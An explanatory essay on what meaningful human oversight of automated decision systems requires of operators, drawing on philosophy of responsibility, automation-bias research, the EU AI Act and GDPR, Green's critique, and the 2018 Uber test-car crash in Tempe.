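# Meaningful human oversight of automated systems: what it demands of operators, and whether one expert can supply it

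## What human oversight means and what makes it meaningful

An automated decision system makes decisions or recommends them to a person. Some use machine learning, and others apply fixed rules written by a programmer. Public agencies use them to work out who qualifies for benefits, banks to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to support diagnosis. Human oversight means that at least one person supervises such a system and can intervene in what it does or in its effects. An operator is a person who does this while the system is in use.

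Many laws and safety policies require human oversight, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say people hope that a human overseer will judge unusual cases better than a machine, bring in ethical considerations, or make the joint decision more accurate. They consider reducing risk the main objective.

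### Where the operator stands

In some systems, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. For example, a caseworker signs each refusal of benefits, or a doctor confirms each diagnosis. Other systems act on their own while an operator watches and can stop or correct them, as the safety driver of a self-driving test car does. Engineers often call the approving operator "in the loop" and the watching operator "on the loop". Some reviewers look at decisions only after they have taken effect, usually by checking a sample.

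Approving every output is difficult when there are many of them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Checking a sample is more manageable, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that harm may have occurred before anyone looks and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

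Putting a person in the right place is not enough to make oversight meaningful, though. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a program that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the program's recommendation. If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

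### From "human control" to "meaningful human control"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had met the same difficulty some years before. In March 2013 a British minister promised the House of Lords that weapon systems would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that an unmanned aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, without human approval, was only a small technical step away and would be legal if the system properly assessed the laws of war. Article 36, a British group that works for legal limits on weapons, compared the two statements in its paper *Killer Robots* (2013). The group argued that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because some human sets some of the parameters of every weapon's mission.

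Article 36 asked instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and named three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the likely effects of an attack. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) later added that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

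The words "individual attacks" mattered to the group because, in its view, one authorisation cannot cover several attacks if each needs its own timely look at the target and the context. Others soon used the phrase "meaningful human control" without those words. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that people were using it to mean control over weapon systems in general, over their critical functions, or over single attacks, and urged them to say which. Veluwenkamp (2022) observed in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term had by then spread well beyond weapons.

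### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and engineers now had a principle but no theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with an account of ordinary human responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting under a phobia fails the first requirement, because the phobia would drive the same behaviour despite strong reasons against it. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons but fails the second, because those reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the account to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

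The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It covers hypothetical cases as well as actual ones, so if the facts or the reasons were different, the system's behaviour would have to differ accordingly.

Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and its possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. The name comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who cannot control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

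One of their illustrations, with a small addition, shows both conditions. A program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but it does well only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background and it has learned to detect snow. Suppose the program now controls a farm gate that should open for the farmer's huskies and stay shut against wolves. Tracking fails, because the gate would stay shut for a husky in the snow and open for a wolf on green grass, however well the program scored on the original photographs. Suppose the farmer then hires someone to sit in a hut, with no view of the animal, and press "confirm" whenever a light signals a husky. There is now a person in the loop, and the gate opens only when that person presses the button, but whether the light comes on still depends on the snow.

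Tracing can fail even when each person has part of what it requires. The programmer may have found out about the snow but assume that the farmer watches the gate. The farmer may know that the neighbours will blame him for their lost sheep but believe that the program recognises wolves. Neither of them both understands the program's limits and feels responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between weapon programmers, who know the machine's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and commanders, who feel responsible but overestimate the machine. They call the result a responsibility gap.

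To repair the gate, someone could retrain the program on pictures with mixed backgrounds and explain its remaining limits to the farmer. The gate might then be under meaningful human control even with nobody standing beside it. Article 36 calls for a positive action by an operator for every attack, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control in the moral sense can work at a distance, through design, training and rules. They doubt, however, that commanders under present conditions would meet the tracing requirement for autonomous weapons. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because that suits the plan, is in control of the weapon and is guilty of wrongdoing.

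### What the operator needs

Tracking and tracing apply to the whole system of designers, rules, machines and users, and don't specify what is required of any one operator. The definitions in the EDPS briefing focus more on the operator. Oversight is "meaningful" if it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. It is "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The two are hard to separate, since involvement that improves decisions already has an effect. Sterz and colleagues treat the words as synonyms in the context of human oversight and use only "effective".

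The EDPS wording focuses on results, whereas Sterz and colleagues ask what a person must have for those results to be likely. They define an operator as effective if and only if the operator has causal power (some available action would avert the risk), epistemic access (the operator knows about the risk and the action), self-control (the operator can actually carry the action out) and fitting intentions (the operator wants to). They reason that a person who lacks any of these cannot reliably avert a risk.

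Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An operator who sees a factory robot's arm swing towards a colleague, wants to stop it, and hits the stop button at once lacks only causal power if the button is disconnected. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option, as distinct from an option that is real but unattractive, such as a working button that halts the whole production line. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the operator can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the program's supplier. A group that can only advise does not have enough power. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS.

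Epistemic access means that the operator knows enough about the situation to make the decision. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. It sometimes includes social or cultural knowledge. The operator can be unsure about a lot and still know enough for the task. A junior doctor who oversees a diagnostic program lacks epistemic access if she does not know the disease well enough to see that a diagnosis is wrong, even if she can overrule any result, is wide awake and wants her patients to do well.

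The third condition, self-control, holds when a person can decide on any course of action open to them and then follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep their mind on it, so the oversight fails even though the controls work and the screens show everything. Lack of sleep, drink and seizures can have the same effect. Boredom affects more than self-control, because an operator whose mind has wandered soon loses track of the facts as well, and they note that self-control often comes before the other capacities. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a clearer case, in which an operator under threat may see the problem and have the means to fix it, but someone else is directing their actions. A split-second reflex can still count as self-controlled, as when a worker hits the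 stop button without deliberating.

An operator with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of the people concerned. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions program and overturns its output whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This operator has full power, knowledge and self-command, and uses them to cause harm. Intentions can also fail without malice. Under Robodebt, a scheme that Australia ran from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, employees were formally responsible for validating computer-generated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions because staff could in theory override the system but worked to targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. That diagnosis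 places much of the blame on the employees, although the intentions at fault were largely management's.

All four conditions come in degrees, and calling an operator effective means they are effective enough for the setting. The paper does not specify how much is enough.

### Responsibility plus fitting intentions

Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The first part rests on a common view in philosophy that a person is morally responsible for something if they had a causal connection to it, knew enough about their situation, and were in charge of their own actions, which are the first three conditions. The racist in the admissions office is therefore fully responsible but ineffective, because they lack fitting intentions. The worker with the dead button is neither effective nor responsible for the injury, so it would be wrong to blame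 them.

An employer who accepts the formula cannot deny operators the means to intervene and still hold them answerable for the result. Some evidence suggests that people see their own position similarly. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. This result concerns people's sense of responsibility and does not establish how responsible they actually are.

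An operator who turns up drunk and misses an alarm is responsible for her decision to drink before her shift and for what foreseeably followed, because she had all three capacities when she made that decision. This idea, called tracing, is needed because the formula, read strictly, seems to excuse her, since she lacked self-control while drunk. Whoever was to blame, the people affected by the missed alarm had no effective oversight that night.

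### What goes wrong in people who watch machines

Psychologists who study automation have found that willing and capable people fall short of these conditions in consistent ways. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot does not notice a gauge moving into the red because no alert sounds. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contradictory evidence. A pilot makes this error by acting on a mistaken alert even though every gauge contradicts it.

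Operators usually have other things to do, and when a system has worked well for a long time, it is rational to attend to those instead, so the bias isn't merely laziness. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

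Sterz and colleagues chart sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, and show automation bias damaging every condition except causal power. It damages epistemic access most directly, because an operator who stops looking for other evidence misses information. They interpret learned carelessness as either a loss of self-control or a drift in intentions. Omission errors are failures of knowledge, since the operator never learns that there is a problem. Commission errors are harder to classify. The operator may not have looked at the other evidence, which would also be a failure of knowledge, or may have seen it and misjudged it by giving it less weight than the machine's output. Skitka designed several scenario studies to distinguish between these two explanations.

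The vigilance decrement is a separate problem, in which a person becomes worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. It can occur without any trust in a machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments by Norman Mackworth as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The decrement weakens self-control first and epistemic access soon after. It does not affect intentions, which is why appeals to conscientiousness do little against it. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare events and does not carry over directly to a reviewer who works through a steady stream of cases. Time pressure is more often the problem for that reviewer, and the chart lists it as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power.

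Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process control, thought the usual remedies shifted the problem without solving it. An alarm can detect rare faults for the operator, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Bainbridge's impossible task

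Bainbridge's deeper objection, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," would apply even if operators never tired. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator did, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the decisions can be fully specified, the computer makes them faster than a person can, takes more factors into account, and applies its criteria more accurately. So no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only check at some higher level whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for saying which ones to accept.

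This argument is about epistemic access, and it is strong where it applies. An operator may have a working stop button, full attention and good intentions, and still have no way to know when to press the button. But the argument has limits, because a system can be better than people overall and still do worse in cases that a person would recognise at once, like the wolf on the green grass. An operator may also have information that the machine lacks, such as what an applicant has just explained on the telephone. The operator can catch such errors without redoing the computer's calculation, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators did catch errors made by automated systems. Bainbridge rules out checking by repeating the computer's work at the same speed with less capacity. She also proposed a way around this difficulty. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's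 decisions, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. The company then loses some of the advantage for which it bought the machine.

Expertise in the task helps an operator meet some of these demands more than others. In Sterz and colleagues' chart, it supports epistemic access and can add to causal power, but it has no entry under self-control or fitting intentions. Mackworth's finding that vigilance drops within about half an hour gives no reason to think experts are exempt. Expertise also fades when the machine does the work. Bainbridge observed that manual skill deteriorates without use and that people retrieve knowledge less easily the less often they need it. She also noted that operators of manually run plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the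 process was doing. An expert who only monitors gets little practice, and in an emergency may have no time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

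## What the EU AI Act requires of designers and operators

The EU's AI Act turns some of these demands into legal duties, which it divides between providers, who develop and supply a system, and deployers, who use it. The duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk". Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including remote biometric identification, hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and asylum. Programs that only carry out rules people wrote mostly fall outside the Act, so it might not cover a scheme like Robodebt, which estimated debts by averaging people's annual income.

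A company cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by putting a person in the loop. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as the law firm Arthur Cox reads them, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change the purpose or area for which a system is intended. Oversight is a condition of complying with the high-risk rules.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

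The consolidated wording as of 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, has five paragraphs. Under the first, providers must design and develop a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A hiring program that gives recruiters no way to see or correct what it is doing breaks this rule on the day it goes on sale, however skilled the recruiters are.

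Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, which they might do by watching it and stepping in. It does not require a person to approve each output. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) went further than Article 14 does when it told readers that the rules forbid employers to let AI make the final hiring choice without a qualified person taking part. The nearest thing to a ban on fully automated hiring decisions is in data-protection law.

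Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular where they persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Providers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For example, the provider of a program meant to help recruiters draw up shortlists should expect that some employers will let it reject applicants without anyone reading their applications.

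Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A program that sends out rejections by itself therefore needs more oversight than one that ranks applications for a recruiter to read. There is no formula for how much oversight a given risk requires. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

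Paragraph 4 lists what the operator must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose an employer buys a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The provider must supply it in such a way that the recruiter who oversees it can do five things:

- understand the program's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice, for example, that everyone with a career break has scored below 40 since the last update;
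- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, which includes knowing whether a score of 80 means "better than 80 percent of applicants" or "80 percent likely to pass probation";
- decide not to use the program in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

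The requirement that the system halt "in a safe state" makes the stop button harder to design. If the recruiter halts the program halfway through a batch, some applicants may already have rejection emails while others hear nothing. Abruptly stopping a moving machine, or a device that is keeping a patient alive, can be the most dangerous option. The provider has to work out in advance which state is safe and how the system will reach it.

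These abilities cover two of the four conditions for effective oversight, epistemic access and causal power, but largely leave out self-control and fitting intentions. The item on automation bias comes closest to covering them, but it requires only awareness, and a recruiter who is aware of the bias can still give in to it at four in the afternoon with 300 applications left. The omission makes some sense in a rule about design, since a provider can build a screen and an override function but has little control over whether the recruiter has slept or wants to treat applicants fairly. To secure those conditions, the law has to work through the employer.

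### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of employers that deploy AI systems. Under Article 26(2), these deployers must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor how it runs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies.

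The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. Authority presumably means that the recruiter can reject a score without asking a manager who is judged on speed. Support is the vaguest of the four terms and may be the most important, because only it could naturally cover time, workload and rest. If an employer hires a qualified recruiter, trains her and gives her the right to overrule the program, but allows her 15 seconds per applicant, the employer has arguably failed only on support. However, Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so a regulator making that case would have little text to rely on.

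Article 26(2) improved on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which contained no such duty. *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal* (Constantino, 2022) criticised the proposal for giving little attention to what overseers are responsible for. The criticism has continued since the duty was added, and *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) complains that nobody says who the person in the loop is or how exactly to do the job. The first complaint is too strong, since the deployer must choose the person according to four criteria, but the second is fair, since Article 26 does not describe what good checking looks like. McClune points to contractors whom OpenAI relied on to grade its model's answers, several of whom reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A deployer could have trouble showing under Article 26 that such a person had failed to check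 properly.

The work is also divided between two organisations. The provider knows where the program tends to fail, but the employer chooses the recruiter and sets her workload, and may not know how long a proper check takes. If the provider's instructions specify five minutes per applicant, an employer who allows 15 seconds breaches them. If they don't specify a time, whether 15 seconds is enough to comply depends on what "support" means.

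Parliament and the Council loosened a related duty in July 2026. Article 4 had required every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI with an awareness of its risks. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still sets a stricter test for people who oversee high-risk systems.

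### Why two people must confirm a face match

The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

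Recital 73, the passage on oversight in the Act's preamble, justifies the extra check by the significant consequences of an incorrect match. Someone misidentified on camera as a wanted person may be stopped or arrested. But severity cannot be the whole explanation, because wrongly refusing an asylum claim can do as much harm, and the Act sets no number of reviewers for asylum decisions.

The preamble does not explain the difference, but some features of face matching make a second check unusually attractive. The two pictures either show the same person or they do not, and a second reviewer can compare them without knowing what the first one concluded. An asylum claim takes far longer to assess, and two competent caseworkers may disagree without either having made a mistake. Face recognition in a public place also scans so many people that even a low error rate produces false matches. If a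 system wrongly matches one passer-by in 10,000 and 50,000 people walk past in a day, it will produce about five false matches even if nobody on the list is there. For other systems, a fixed number of reviewers would fit poorly with Article 14(3), which ties oversight to the risk and context, and with the deployer's freedom to organise its staff.

The value of the second person depends on the two reviewers working "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm about one in a hundred, but if the second reviewer simply goes along with the first, the figure stays at one in ten. Recital 73 does little to secure this independence. Both reviewers may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person who runs the system, and it may be enough that the system's logs record the two verifications.

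The two-person rule can be set aside in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government can therefore legislate to remove the second reviewer where one is most needed, since police and border agencies are among the main users of this technology and are the ones who can detain people on the basis of a match.

When police use an AI system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convict, Article 26(10) requires them to get authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They do not need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. In either case, they may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person solely on the system's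 output.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and many web pages still give that date. The Brussels Times article also gave it to employers that August, a few weeks after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had changed it. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

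AI in machines such as factory robots no longer follows this timetable. The Omnibus places it mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions these requirements must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so after a single lawful sale the provider can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private users have no such deadline. A bank that adopts a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes it may never come under Article 14 or Article 26(2).

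### The standard and the guidance

Providers will probably rely less on the text of Article 14 than on a technical standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a series of standards for the Act. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. This is the "presumption of conformity" described in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

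Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, still referred to a single draft, prEN 18229-1, that was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The version of that draft released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The German standards institute published the oversight draft in August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The oversight draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity. The only standard in the series known to have reached that stage is EN 18286, on quality management, which took effect on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

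The draft oversight standard covers several matters that Article 14 leaves out. It sorts measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. It has clauses on overload, how quickly a person must react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that Article 14 calls for. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of blocking unreviewed outputs, and the reviewers' competence and independence from each other. If these clauses survive into the final version, they could supply much of the detail that critics find missing from the Act, although providers can show compliance without following the standard.

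Official guidance is further behind. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft came out more than three months after its legal deadline and leaves guidance on compliance for later. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover both the provider's and the deployer's oversight duties, but it sets no date for them. For now, the closest thing to an official manual is the Spanish guideline, which offers practical recommendations until the standards are ready.

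### The data-protection route

People in the EU already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives them the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article covers fixed-rule programs as well as AI.

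Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's high-risk status under the AI Act. It can, however, take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions that are *solely* automated. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who has no influence on the decision.

In guidelines from 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data-protection authorities, warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. For the review to be more than a token gesture, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who sees only a score, or who needs a manager's permission to depart from it, fails this test even if she reviews every case.

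*Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, recommends that organisations log each human review, including any decision to challenge or override the system and the reasons for it. It also recommends testing the review process on a sample of decisions. An auditor can use the logs to calculate the override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. A rate near zero is a reason to investigate further, since it could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping outputs or that the system is rarely wrong. Testing reviewers on cases with known errors can help show which explanation is right.

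In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company produced a credit score and a person at another company used it. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and maintained that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision. On that view the applicant was stuck, because the lender was the only company that had decided anything, and it could not explain the score as SCHUFA could.

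The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The ruling makes it harder to treat a signature at the end of the process as proof that a person decided, because the test is how far the outcome depends on the score. But the Court did not say how strong that reliance must be. The ruling probably covers a lender that follows the score in 99 percent of cases, but it may not cover one that reads each file and follows the score in 70 percent.

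### Green's objection

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules of this kind are fundamentally mistaken. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

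Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He cites research in which people deferred to automated advice, judged its accuracy poorly, and made outcomes less accurate or less fair when they overrode it. Explaining how the algorithm produced its advice did not reliably help. On this evidence, replacing a token reviewer with a "meaningful" one will not achieve much, because the task itself is difficult.

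He also argues that the oversight rule makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms that might not have survived scrutiny on their own merits. An agency can reassure the public by pointing to the official who has the last word. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and show with empirical evidence that its planned human oversight will work. If no such evidence exists, the agency would have to run the tests first. It could then go ahead only if the justification was approved in a public, democratic review. Under most current rules, critics have to show that oversight is failing after the system is in use.

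Defenders of the AI Act can answer that Article 14 does not make the operator the main safeguard. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers clear information, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite these measures, and it does not replace them. For example, a provider cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate hiring program on the ground that a recruiter will catch its mistakes. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes oversight as an added human layer of safety.

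This answers the charge that the law relies on the operator alone, but it is a weaker answer to Green's evidence about what operators can do. A provider has to judge whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable, and it may count the operator's oversight among those precautions. If the operator catches far fewer errors than the provider assumed, the system is more dangerous than its documentation indicates, and including the operator has helped the provider bring it to market. A clause in the draft standard may help by limiting the residual risk that a provider can leave to measures carried out by the deployer. Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to show in a trial that operators catch the system's mistakes.

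The Act contains a weaker version of Green's proposal. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score people's credit, must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027 and that the duty applies from 2 December 2027. Deployers will have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but they will not need its approval to use the system. Article 27 also does not require them to produce evidence that the oversight they describe works.

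## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from the self-driving division of Uber, the ride-hailing company, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a trained operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed, but Uber rarely checked whether its operators were watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from sensor logs and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

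### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving software and sensors, including radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
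| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still |
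| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and holds off braking |
| about 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the software off; the car is doing 39 mph |

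She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked Herzberg the whole time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It used an object's earlier positions to help predict where it would go next, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training covered the hazard, so the company knew about it and left the operator to deal with it.

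Uber built in the delay at 1.2 seconds to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. It had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the car could manage about 9. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than the limit allowed, the software waited one second before doing anything. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert them when it began. If braking within the limit could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

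### How the operator became the last safeguard

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car began braking 1.4 seconds before the actual moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software registered the emergency. It missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This was a best case because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either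 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber fixed the incompatibility between the two systems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, and the systems then ran together.

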